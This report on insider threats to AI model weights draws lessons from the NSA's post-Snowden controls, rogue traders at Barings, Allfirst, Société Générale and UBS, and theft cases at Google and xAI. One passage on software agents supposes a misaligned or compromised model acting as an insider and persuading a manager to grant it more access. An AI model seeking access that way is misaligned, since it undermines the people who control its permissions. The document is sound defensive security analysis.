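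According to Rappler, Alexander said no red flags went up during the theft. He promised to track what administrators were doing and taking, and to introduce a two-person rule. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* describes the version under consideration in June 2013, which would have required two people with comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone could access highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. A month later, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reports, Alexander said the NSA had developed a rule requiring two administrators to work together to access key information.

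In August Alexander announced that the NSA would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013). The Washington Times reported that the cuts would happen over several years, as the agency moved to a cloud system in which machines would transfer and store sensitive data.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), doubted that any administrator could automate 90 percent of the job. He expected an agency with so much computing power to need thousands of administrators, some of whom would become whistleblowers. But in *Protecting Against Leakers*, he also called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, and said Alexander was doing this too late. Both views can be right, because an organization gains from having fewer administrators even if it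 never gets close to doing without them.

### What the auditors found in 2016

The NSA's response to the leak grew into 40 projects called "Secure the Net". In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked for an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports the findings of an audit of seven projects that dealt with privileged access.

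| Project | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of administration with tiers of access | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove access that people don't need | Effective |
| Require two people in data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Monitor privileged users' activity with software | Not effective |
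| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effective |

The auditors found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had made progress on controlling who entered the rooms but didn't supervise the people and equipment inside closely enough.

The NSA tried to reduce its number of privileged users but failed. Before the leak, it didn't know how many it had. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013 the agency took privileged access away from some users and made them reapply with a written reason. This gave it a baseline, but it reported the baseline as a reduction and declared the project complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number of privileged users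 then rose steadily.

The NSA's list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency made everybody reapply for this permission too. It compared the number of requests with an old estimate that it couldn't support, and again claimed a reduction. The number of approved people grew over the following year.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA cut its administrators. This is compatible with the audit, because the agency removed access from people who didn't need it but could still have ended up with more privileged users overall. The audit's numbers are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders can't tell how close the NSA came to a 90 percent cut.

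The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency had put taking action ahead of assessing specific risks. It did not assess those risks until April 2016, nearly three years after the leak. The NSA answered that it had needed to act urgently and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the danger. The auditors accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk.

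The House Intelligence Committee was harsher, concluding in its *Snowden report highlights* that the NSA and other intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent another massive leak. The Intercept reported that Snowden called the committee's report "rifled with obvious falsehoods" and that the journalist Barton Gellman also criticised it. The audit is better evidence about the controls, because the auditors visited sites, interviewed privileged users and asked the agency for proof.

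An AI developer can copy the best part of the NSA's reform by withdrawing all privileged permissions at once and making people request them again. It has to do this repeatedly, because the number of privileged roles can grow back. If a company cut these roles to 20 and the number then grew by 10 percent a year, it would have 32 after five years, and the expected number of theft attempts would be 60 percent higher than just after the cut.

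### Supervisors who can't follow the work

The NSA's proposed two-person rule called for people with comparable experience, but Microsoft had a very different arrangement for some of the Defense Department's cloud systems. Dudley (2025), in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, reported for the news organisation ProPublica that engineers in China helped maintain these systems, overseen by American "digital escorts" with security clearances. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical expertise to supervise the engineers properly. Microsoft had developed the arrangement about a decade earlier, and it was critical to winning the government's cloud business.

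The escorts took direction from the engineers they were supposed to supervise. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would not know if a script with an innocent name did something malicious. The data on these systems included material that directly supports military operations. Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department* cites an advertisement offering escorts $18 to $28 an hour, pay that is unlikely to attract experienced engineers.

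In August 2025 the Defense Department sent Microsoft a letter about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. The next month it banned cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems. It also required a digital record of any maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). A skilled reviewer can use such a record to check for problems later, but it doesn't help an escort understand a command before it runs.

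In the probability model, q is close to 1 for an escort like this, because almost any bad request that looks ordinary will get through. Rescreening the escort every month could reveal that they had become dishonest, but it wouldn't change q, because the danger Erickson described involves an honest escort.

AI developers could end up with the same problem. Under the SL5 draft, only the most heavily vetted staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort. One of them must accompany anyone else who enters, including suppliers' technicians, and the company must log everything the visitors do. A chip maker's technician will usually know more about the hardware than the escort does, so if the company chooses escorts mainly because they pass the vetting, they may be loyal but unable to tell what they are approving. The company could add an engineer who understands the repair, or it could let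 technicians replace only whole units and keep the old units on site itself.

The Microsoft case also shows how hard it can be for a customer to learn who has access. The company repeatedly said it had told the government about the arrangement, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers. An AI developer that rents machines from a cloud provider should ask how many people can administer them, where those people work and who supervises them.

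### Where rescreening does most good

Rescreening is most useful for the few administrators whose powers a company can't yet limit in other ways. In the earlier example, 20 people need a second approver to copy weights and 180 employees have no permission to copy them. To test the claim, suppose the company also has eight administrators who could defeat the controls alone, that each has the same 1 in 2,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, and that screening still catches 30 percent of thieves in time.

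| Group | Expected thefts a year | Prevented by screening the whole group | Prevented per person screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 administrators who can act alone | 0.004 | 0.0012 | 0.00015 |
| 20 people who need a second approver | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 180 other employees | 0.009 | 0.0027 | 0.000015 |

Screening an administrator prevents five times as many expected thefts as screening someone who needs a second approver, and ten times as many as screening one of the other employees. This supports starting with the administrators. But screening all eight would prevent only 8 percent of the company's expected thefts, because most of the risk comes from the 180 people.

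Access design also prevents more theft by administrators than screening them does. If a second person had to approve each administrator's requests, and let through 20 percent of the bad ones, expected thefts by administrators would fall from 0.004 to 0.0008 a year. That reduction is nearly three times what screening them would achieve. With that approval in place, screening an administrator would be worth no more than screening anyone else who needs an approver.

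A foreign intelligence service would probably concentrate on the administrators. This strengthens the case for screening them because they would be more likely to attempt a theft, but weakens it because the service could prepare its agents to pass. Suppose their chance of attempting a theft rose to 1 in 200 and the share that screening catches fell to 10 percent. Each check would then prevent 0.0005 thefts a year, more than three times the original figure. If the service's agents could pass every check, screening would prevent nothing.

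Snowden's case suggests that the checks should cover more than records. He already held a Top Secret clearance. At the 2013 hearing, Representative Dutch Ruppersberger said Snowden had lost some jobs, and the House committee's later report emphasized workplace grievances. Snowden disputes that report, but if it is right about the grievances, record checks would have missed them, as they would have missed Teixeira's warning signs.

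Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that most known insiders became threats after they joined, as Herbig's cases also suggest. But they say specialists still struggle to find reliable early signs. A developer with only eight administrators can at least talk regularly with each of them and their managers. Schneier put the cost of a Top Secret clearance at about $4,000, so even checks at that price would cost about $32,000 for all eight.

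False alarms would be harder to manage among the administrators. At the polygraph's sensitive setting, roughly one of the eight would fail in each round even if all were loyal. If that person is one of the two who run the logs, suspending them leaves nobody to check the other's work. The company would need trained substitutes, which would increase the number of people it has to trust.

Rescreening can't cover software agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks and may hold their own credentials. Martin and Mercer note that checks on criminal records, work history or debts have no direct equivalent for an AI system. A developer can test a model's behaviour far more often than it can interview an employee, but good results don't guarantee how the model will act with new instructions or after someone has tampered with it. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised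 models as a distinct insider threat, though they leave specific measures to later versions of the draft. Access design therefore has to protect the weights from agents. Each agent should have its own identity and permissions that cover one task and expire when it ends, and should need a person's approval for anything sensitive. A second copy of the same model is a poor approver because it may share the first one's faults. Martin and Mercer also warn of *privilege creep*, the gradual build-up of permissions that nobody withdraws, and suggest that an AI system might persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its job.

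## Rogue traders and segregation of duties in banks

Banks let traders commit large sums every day and rely on segregation of duties, the principle behind Clark and Wilson's model, to stop them from hiding what they do. When this fails, the loss can be big enough to bring in regulators or outside investigators, who then publish what went wrong, whereas no comparable record exists for AI developers.

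Inquiries at Barings, Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS show how traders got past controls that looked adequate on paper, and which colleagues had noticed something wrong. They can't show how often segregation of duties works, because a bank that catches a false trade on the first day has little to investigate.

### How a bank divides a trade

Suppose a trader in a bank's *front office* reports buying an option on Japanese yen from a bank in Tokyo. (An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) The trader enters the trade in their own bank's system. The *middle office*, which controls risk, values the option at market prices and checks that the trader's total risk is within a limit. The *back office* asks the Tokyo bank to confirm the trade, makes the payment and records it in the accounts.

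If the trader invented the option, the Tokyo bank will reply that it knows nothing about it. If the trader lied about its value, the middle office will find a different price in the market. To keep a false entry on the books, a trader therefore has to deceive both offices or keep them from checking.

### Barings: one man in charge of both offices

Barings was Britain's oldest merchant bank. Nick Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore, where he bet on Japanese shares and bonds and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. He could do this because he ran both the front office and the back office. The bank collapsed in February 1995 after losing £827 million, the figure given in *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’*.

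The official account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). When the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, presented it to Parliament, he said that the Singapore office had no segregation of duties, although an auditor had called its controls satisfactory (Hansard, 1995). Three days later, Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the causes given in the report included Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" (Hansard, 1995).

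Barings' internal auditors called in August 1994 for Leeson to stop supervising the accounts immediately, The Independent reports, but nothing happened. Traders in the Singapore office also knew that much of the apparently profitable business was fictitious. Meanwhile, the London office sent Singapore £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital, to pay for Leeson's trades. An inquiry report quoted in The Independent concluded that Barings could probably have saved itself as late as the end of January 1995, when the losses were a quarter of their final size.

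### Allfirst: confirmations that nobody requested

Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, had three separate offices and still lost $691.2 million. The boards of both banks hired the consultancy Promontory Financial Group and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to find out why. The firms' *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) explains how a currency trader, John Rusnak, hid the losses. The investigators had only 30 days, and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

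Rusnak entered fake options trades in pairs. In each pair, Allfirst supposedly sold an option to a bank in Asia and bought a similar one from the same bank for the same price, so no money had to change hands. The option Allfirst had "sold" expired the same day, which removed the liability from its books. The one it had "bought" lasted about a month and looked like an asset valuable enough to cover Rusnak's losses on real trades. When it was about to expire, he entered another pair.

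Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade, but Rusnak apparently persuaded a back-office employee that these pairs didn't need confirming because they involved no net payment. Skipping the confirmations also saved the employee from phoning Tokyo and Singapore in the middle of the night.

The middle office was supposed to value Rusnak's trades with independent prices, but it took the prices from a spreadsheet fed by Rusnak's own computer. An analyst in the bank's risk assessment group noticed this in July 2000 and wrote, "This is a failed procedure." A colleague told her that Allfirst wouldn't pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. The following spring, she and her successor found that the yen and euro prices had been rerouted through Rusnak's computer. Rusnak had falsified prices, but nobody checked for this, and the bank didn't fix the feed until October 2001.

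The auditors were unlucky as well as careless. In August 2000 they checked the confirmations for 25 transactions. Only one was a currency option, and it was real. Rusnak had invented about half of the 63 currency options then on the books, so checking two options instead of one would have given the auditors about a 75 percent chance of finding a fake.

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor at Allfirst saw two trade tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. The supervisor says he told the employee to confirm them and all similar trades in future, though the employee remembers a vaguer instruction. At the end of January the supervisor found 12 unconfirmed trades and ordered phone calls that night to the Asian banks involved. Allfirst's policy had always required this check, but nobody had carried it out before. The banks said they had no such options, which exposed the fraud.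 The trader, Rusnak, then produced 12 written confirmations with counterfeit logos, which he had stored in a computer file labelled "fake docs".

### Société Générale: checks at predictable times

Jérôme Kerviel worked in the middle office of the French bank Société Générale before becoming a trader. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, puts the loss from his unauthorized trades at €4.9 billion.

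Kerviel bet on rising or falling share prices and entered invented trades that seemed to offset the risk. The inspectors counted 947 of these. He gave many of them start dates well in the future, because banks normally confirm such trades only a few days before they take effect. He cancelled them before the bank was due to confirm them and entered new ones. He also hid profits with accounting adjustments, which he knew the bank checked only at the end of each month. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter these adjustments, but the software didn't stop traders from doing it.

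Société Générale had no control on cancelled or modified trades. Its many other controls raised 93 alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. The inspectors found that staff rarely broke the written procedures for handling alerts, but also rarely looked further than the procedures required. Kerviel usually satisfied them by giving an explanation or cancelling the trade, and seven times he backed up his story with forged emails.

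Some alerts came from outside the bank. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent two letters about Kerviel's trading. One mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours, but Kerviel's manager did not investigate.

The middle-office assistant assigned to Kerviel's trades reported to a separate division and should have been the first to check them. Instead, the assistant entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. The inspectors thought he might have been an accomplice but left that question to the courts. Kerviel also had no immediate manager from January to April 2007, after the previous one resigned, and in March he signed off some of his own results.

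In January 2008 Kerviel replaced the supposed counterparty in eight invented trades with an outside firm, which made the risk figures jump. When staff asked about the jump, Kerviel cancelled the trades, and the staff closed the alert. But accountants working out how much capital the bank needed had received a copy of the data the day before the cancellation. They kept asking about the eight trades until Kerviel named a different firm as the counterparty. A colleague suggested phoning that firm, and the bank discovered that the trades were fictitious.

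Kerviel insisted that his superiors had known about the excessive trading all along, which they denied. Mediapart, a French news site, describes a report that also questioned the superiors' denial because of the many alerts in 2007. The bank's own inspectors found no evidence that any superior knew, but the bank had an interest in that finding. Even if the bank's account is true, the managers had plenty of reasons to look more closely.

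### UBS: warnings sent to the former supervisor

UBS, a Swiss bank, reviewed its defences after Société Générale's loss. Three years later, it lost $2.3 billion through unauthorized trading by Kweku Adoboli in London. The FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, fined UBS £29.7 million for poor risk controls and a lack of care (*Final Notice*, 2012).

Adoboli hid his real positions behind fictitious trades, some with a counterparty entered only as "internal". The software didn't require him to say which part of UBS this was, or create a matching entry there.

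Unlike Société Générale, UBS had built a system that reported cancelled, amended and late trades to supervisors. But in April 2011 the bank moved Adoboli's desk to another division, and reports on its main products kept going to the desk's previous supervisor. The equivalent report on futures didn't work until late August, and then went only to the traders on the desk.

Back-office staff found mismatches between Adoboli's trades and the bank's other records. But they saw their job as helping traders clear them up, and usually accepted the explanations they got. The FSA suggests that some middle-office staff may also have sided with the traders because they hoped to join them. In August alone, Adoboli asked finance staff to leave a total of $1.6 billion out of the profit figures, supposedly while he sorted out errors, and a junior employee didn't properly challenge him.

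The 2008 review had suggested a closer look at Adoboli's area because it was unusually complex. In December 2010, when Adoboli had been concealing trades for two years, UBS decided this was unnecessary because auditors had recently covered the desk.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks in the United States must have a guideline that bars each trader from trading for two weeks a year, while someone else takes over the trader's work. Rusnak had to keep renewing his options and Kerviel had to cancel trades before their confirmation dates, so a colleague covering for either man would probably have faced questions they couldn't answer.

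Singapore's futures exchange asked about account 88888 while Leeson was away, and nobody at Barings could explain it, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*. The bank didn't act in time, so leave helps only if someone follows up on what it reveals.

Compulsory leave is cheap because most employees take two weeks' holiday anyway. The main expense is training somebody to fill in, which a company should do for any critical role. Because the leave applies to everyone, a manager doesn't have to suspect anyone. An honest employee gets a holiday, but could lose their job over a false alarm in rescreening.

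Rusnak got around the two-week leave rule by trading from his computer while on holiday. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz therefore recommended cutting off remote access for the full two weeks and severely restricting phone calls to the office. Four times, a manager at Société Générale formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave, but accepted his explanation that his father had died.

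An AI developer could suspend all of an administrator's accounts for two weeks and have a colleague take over the work. If the administrator had been deleting log entries every few days or maintaining a hidden account, the colleague might notice. The suspension would also test whether the company can withdraw someone's access, which it will need to do when people leave.

Mandatory leave would be much less useful against someone who copies the weights once. A fraud that lasts for years has to continue through each annual leave, but a thief could start copying after returning from leave and finish long before the next one, even under a strict egress limit.

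### What AI developers can learn from the banks

A separate control team can still depend on the person it is supposed to check. Allfirst had a risk control team, but that team got its prices from the trader. An AI developer's security team would have the same weakness if it relied on the training job to report how much data leaves the training cluster, because an engineer who can change the job could also change the figures. The team should measure the traffic on the network itself. At Société Générale, only assistants were supposed to enter adjustments, but the software did not enforce that rule. The developer should therefore also ask engineers to try approving their own requests, to check that its software blocks them.

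Reporting lines matter too. The heads of all three offices at Allfirst reported to the same treasurer, who was responsible for both trading profits and the controls on trading. If the head of an AI project manages the people who approve copies of its weights, those people may hesitate to delay a launch.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Leeson had worked in settlements before he ran the Singapore business, and he developed and installed its back-office system, according to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*. An AI developer can withdraw the permissions of an engineer who moves from security to research, but the engineer will still know which alerts the security team ignores. The team can make that knowledge less useful by doing some checks at random times and reviewing cancelled requests as well as completed ones. Société Générale's accountants could question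 the eight cancelled trades because they had an earlier copy of the data. This is another reason to store logs with a separate team.

Firms also have to reassign responsibilities when people change jobs. UBS changed the desk's supervisor without changing who received the warnings. An AI developer's approval system could refuse any request from a team with no current supervisor on record, which would quickly force somebody to update it.

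Managers rarely question traders who appear to be making money. The Independent reports that Leeson's superiors at Barings thought he was a star trader. Adoboli's desk earned $9 million in all of 2010 and $52 million in the second quarter of 2011 alone, and his managers never asked how. When the desk broke a risk limit that summer, a supervisor congratulated its traders on the day's profit but reminded them to ask permission first. At Allfirst, Rusnak's manager warned back-office staff that they would lose their jobs if their questions drove Rusnak to quit.

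AI developers compete hard for a few outstanding researchers, and an approver may feel similar pressure when one of them asks for the weights. Randomly chosen approvers from other teams would help, as the experiments on checking also suggest. So would a rule that nobody can close an alert based only on an explanation from the person it concerns. Phone calls to the supposed counterparties exposed both Rusnak and Kerviel. Similarly, if an engineer says the safety team needs a checkpoint, the approver can call the safety team to confirm this.

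Rescreening would probably have done little in these cases, because neither Rusnak nor Kerviel would have had unexplained wealth for a financial check to find. Rusnak seemed to live within his declared income, and Société Générale's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had embezzled money. Rusnak also went to church regularly and served on a school board with the treasurer, who considered him a man of good character and so watched him less closely.

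There were warning signs in the office, however. In 1999 the head of Allfirst's back office gave the treasurer a collection of staff emails about Rusnak's aggressive behaviour. The treasurer called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect. An AI developer that reassesses staff would learn more by asking the people who check their work than by ordering another credit report.

### Why weight theft is different

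A trading fraud takes constant work to hide, and the bank can limit the damage by closing the trader's positions. All four banks would have lost much less if they had acted sooner.

| Bank | Unauthorized or concealed trading began | Bank discovered it | Position at an earlier date | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | 1992 | February 1995 | Loss of over £200 million at the end of 1994 | £827 million |
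| Allfirst | About 1997 | February 2002 | Loss of $300.8 million at the end of 2000 | $691.2 million |
| Société Générale | 2005 | January 2008 | Profit of €1.5 billion at the end of 2007 | €4.9 billion |
| UBS | December 2008 | September 2011 | Much smaller trades before June 2011 | $2.3 billion |

If Allfirst had caught Rusnak at the end of 2000, more than three years after the fraud may have begun, it would have avoided $390 million of its loss. Société Générale would have made money if it had stopped Kerviel at New Year. Instead, Kerviel built up a new €49 billion position in less than three weeks, and the bank lost €6.4 billion on it, offset only by the previous year's hidden profit.

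Once a thief has a complete copy of a model's weights outside the company, the developer can't get it back. The developer can still dismiss the thief and protect its next model, but discovering the theft an hour later is hardly better than discovering it a year later. Alerts and audits therefore protect the weights only if someone can act on them before the copying finishes.

Banks also have evidence that an AI developer lacks. A real trade has a counterparty with its own records, and someone eventually has to pay. When Allfirst's staff phoned counterparties in Asia, they could check the bank's records against the counterparties' own. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing, and the recipient won't confirm the transfer.

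AI developers can check actions in advance more easily than banks can. Allfirst made about 100 currency trades a day, according to notes written at its parent company in 1997, and a bank can't keep a trader waiting for permission while prices change, so it has to check trades afterwards. In the earlier example, 20 engineers make a total of 100 requests a week, and few copies of model weights are so urgent that they can't wait an hour. A developer can therefore require the second person to check every copy before it starts.

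## Insider cases at AI and technology companies

An engineer who has copied files can leave the company, unlike a rogue trader, who has to stay at the desk to keep a fraud hidden. Several people accused of taking material from technology companies were on their way to another job. Which measure could have helped depends on when the files were taken. For example, closing someone's accounts on their last day does nothing about files taken a month earlier.

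Some of these cases rest on accusations. People charged with a crime are presumed innocent until convicted, and a company's lawsuit gives only the company's side.

| Person and employer | When it happened, or allegedly happened | Legal position | Could closing accounts at departure have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Mostly 8 to 19 months before resigning | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing | No |
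| Xuechen Li, xAI | Three days before resigning | Sued by xAI | No |
| Chang Liu, Apple | After leaving | Accused by Apple | Yes |
| Muneeb Akhter, a US government contractor | Minutes after dismissal | Charged in 2025 | Yes |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | While employed | Charged in October 2026 | No |

### Google: files copied months before leaving

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The department's summary of the trial evidence, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, dates the theft from about May 2022 to April 2023. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, nearly eight months after the last upload described in the indictment.

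Google monitored some transfers from its network and let only employees with a related job, including Ding, open these files. He copied text from the files into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, an average of about three a day.

An egress limit designed for model weights would not have stopped this. At 1 megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to transfer, while all 1,000 files would have taken about 17 minutes if each was 1 megabyte.

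Vetting could have drawn on more evidence. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding then spent five months in China, joined Rongshu's investor meetings, and by May 2023 had founded his own company there. Google's employment agreement barred conflicting outside work, but Ding did not tell Google about either company.

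Scheduled rescreening might still have missed all this. Ding started work in May 2019, so with checks every 18 months, as in the lowest tier of the SL5 draft, one would have fallen about a week before the first upload and the next six months after the main series ended. RAND's six-month interval would have put a check in November 2022, halfway through the series. By then Ding had received a job offer in a private email, which no record search would find, and had travelled to China, which an honest employee might also do to visit relatives.

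Google had its best chance to stop Ding in December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded more files on 2 December, this time from China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

Google suspended Ding's network access on about 29 December, three days after he resigned, having just learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. Its staff searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads. The same search on 8 December would have found them three weeks sooner. As at Société Générale, staff had responded to an alert by asking the person concerned about it, and had accepted his explanation.

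An earlier suspension could not have recovered the files, because they were already in Ding's personal account, where Google's access controls had no effect. The Department of Justice says he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he signed the statement.

A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while he was in China. Google compares badge records with login locations, so the scans could have exposed him if he had logged in from China on the same days. A company shouldn't treat a badge record as proof that the badge's owner is in the building, because someone else can scan it.

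A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The trade-secret convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. At trial, his lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

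On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports an additional fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the offence. Even so, someone who expects to build a company on stolen files might accept the risk of a year in prison, so a developer can't rely on the courts to deter theft.

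### xAI: files allegedly copied three days before notice

Xuechen Li was one of about 20 early engineers on Grok, the main model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and had broad access to the company's confidential information. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li copied documents from a company laptop to a personal system on the day he gained access to the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. Three days later, on 28 July 2025, he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI also says he renamed and compressed the files, deleted logs, and then signed a false statement that he had kept nothing.

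xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed its logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, the company alleges that Li changed the password of an account holding some of the files that same day. It says he confessed a few days later, in meetings and in a handwritten note, and then handed over devices.

Li did not respond to The San Francisco Standard's request for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing in September 2025, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Such an order preserves the status quo while a case continues and does not establish that Li took anything.

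xAI has had less success against his new employer. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed its separate lawsuit against OpenAI for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend it again. The judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open whether Li copied the files.

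Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took trade secrets before leaving and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. He pleaded guilty in May 2022.

If xAI's account is right, cutting Li's access the moment he resigned would have been three days too late. Rescreening would have had to detect a change of loyalty that may have left no record except a job offer from a rival. Blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts might have worked, and so might requiring a second person to approve bulk downloads of code.

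### What CERT found about departures

CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects cases of insider crime, found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. It therefore proposed that when someone resigns, the employer search the previous month's email for large amounts of data sent to outside addresses.

Ding's case fits CERT's finding, because he uploaded files 24 days before he resigned. But a 30-day search would have missed his earlier uploads of more than 1,000 files. A search of email alone would also have missed anything that he or Li sent to a personal cloud account through the web. A developer should search as far back as its logs go, at least for people who held privileged roles. Google could find Ding's first upload because it still had records from 19 months before.

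CERT's pattern may also partly reflect how companies catch thieves. Employers watch departing staff most closely, so they are more likely to discover a theft in that month than one by somebody who stays for years.

Searching quickly can still limit the damage from stolen documents. If xAI had reviewed Li's activity on the day he resigned, it would have learned of the alleged copying after three days instead of 17. That would have left three weeks to seek a court order before his planned start at OpenAI. In Ding's case, the FBI used search warrants to find the files in his personal accounts. The same search would help much less after a theft of model weights, because a foreign intelligence service won't obey an American court and needs only one copy.

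### Apple and the Akhter brothers: access after leaving

In July 2026 Apple alleged that Chang Liu could still access its file storage after leaving for OpenAI. If the allegation is true, Apple also failed to revoke the access of someone it knew had left.

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that held data for US government agencies. According to prosecutors, the contractor dismissed both in February 2025 and closed Sohaib's account but overlooked Muneeb's. They allege that Muneeb began deleting databases within minutes and deleted about 96 in all.

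The brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to hacking offences that involved State Department systems, and the contractor reportedly dismissed them after learning of this history. A check before hiring could have found it. If prosecutors are right, the late discovery also did harm, because it gave both brothers a reason to be angry while one of them still had access. A company that rescreens its staff therefore needs to be able to cut off a person's access before telling them the result.

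### How to withdraw access

A company that relies on managers to remember every account will miss some. Software can do most of the work in this order:

1. **Start from the personnel system.** When a manager records a resignation, dismissal or transfer, the personnel system should tell the access system immediately. If it sends updates only at night, a person could keep access for up to 24 hours, while the two-terabyte model in the earlier example takes 27 minutes to copy.
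2. **End live sessions.** Someone who signed in that morning holds a *token*, a piece of data that proves the sign-in. Many services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the account still exists, so closing the account alone may leave the person connected for hours.
3. **Revoke keys that programs use.** Engineers create keys so that their scripts can reach storage without a password. These keys often keep working after the engineer's account closes, and the company can find them only if it records who created each one.
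4. **Lock and collect devices.** Google locked Ding's laptop remotely on about 29 December and collected it on 4 January. The remote lock covered the days in between.
5. **Change shared credentials.** Anyone who knew an emergency password still knows it after leaving, so the company has to replace it.
6. **Test the result.** A person who didn't carry out the earlier steps should try the old credentials and compare the list of closed accounts with the list of open ones.

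When a company dismisses someone, it should finish the first three steps before the meeting ends. If it dismisses two people at once, it should check both.

Suppose a company splits the key to a backup of its model weights into three shares, any two of which can recover the key. If one holder leaves and the company only gives a successor a new share of the same key, the old share still works with the other holders' shares. Two former employees who had kept their shares could recover the key together. To prevent this, the company has to create a new key, encrypt the backup again and destroy the copy encrypted with the old key.

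Accounts left open after employees leave can offset a cut in privileged roles. Suppose a company has 200 such roles and 15 percent of the people in them leave each year. If it fails to close one in ten of their accounts, 15 former employees will still have access after five years. A company that then cut its official list to 20 would have 35 people who could reach the weights. Just-in-time access reduces this risk, because a forgotten account has no permissions until a colleague approves a request.

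People who resign usually work for a few more weeks. They need email and documents to hand over their work, but few need to copy a model, so a developer can withdraw privileged roles as soon as someone gives notice. It should apply this rule to everyone, so that nobody takes it as an accusation. However, someone who expects to lose interesting work at once may hide a job offer for longer, and a thief who knows the rule will copy first and resign afterwards, as xAI says Li did.

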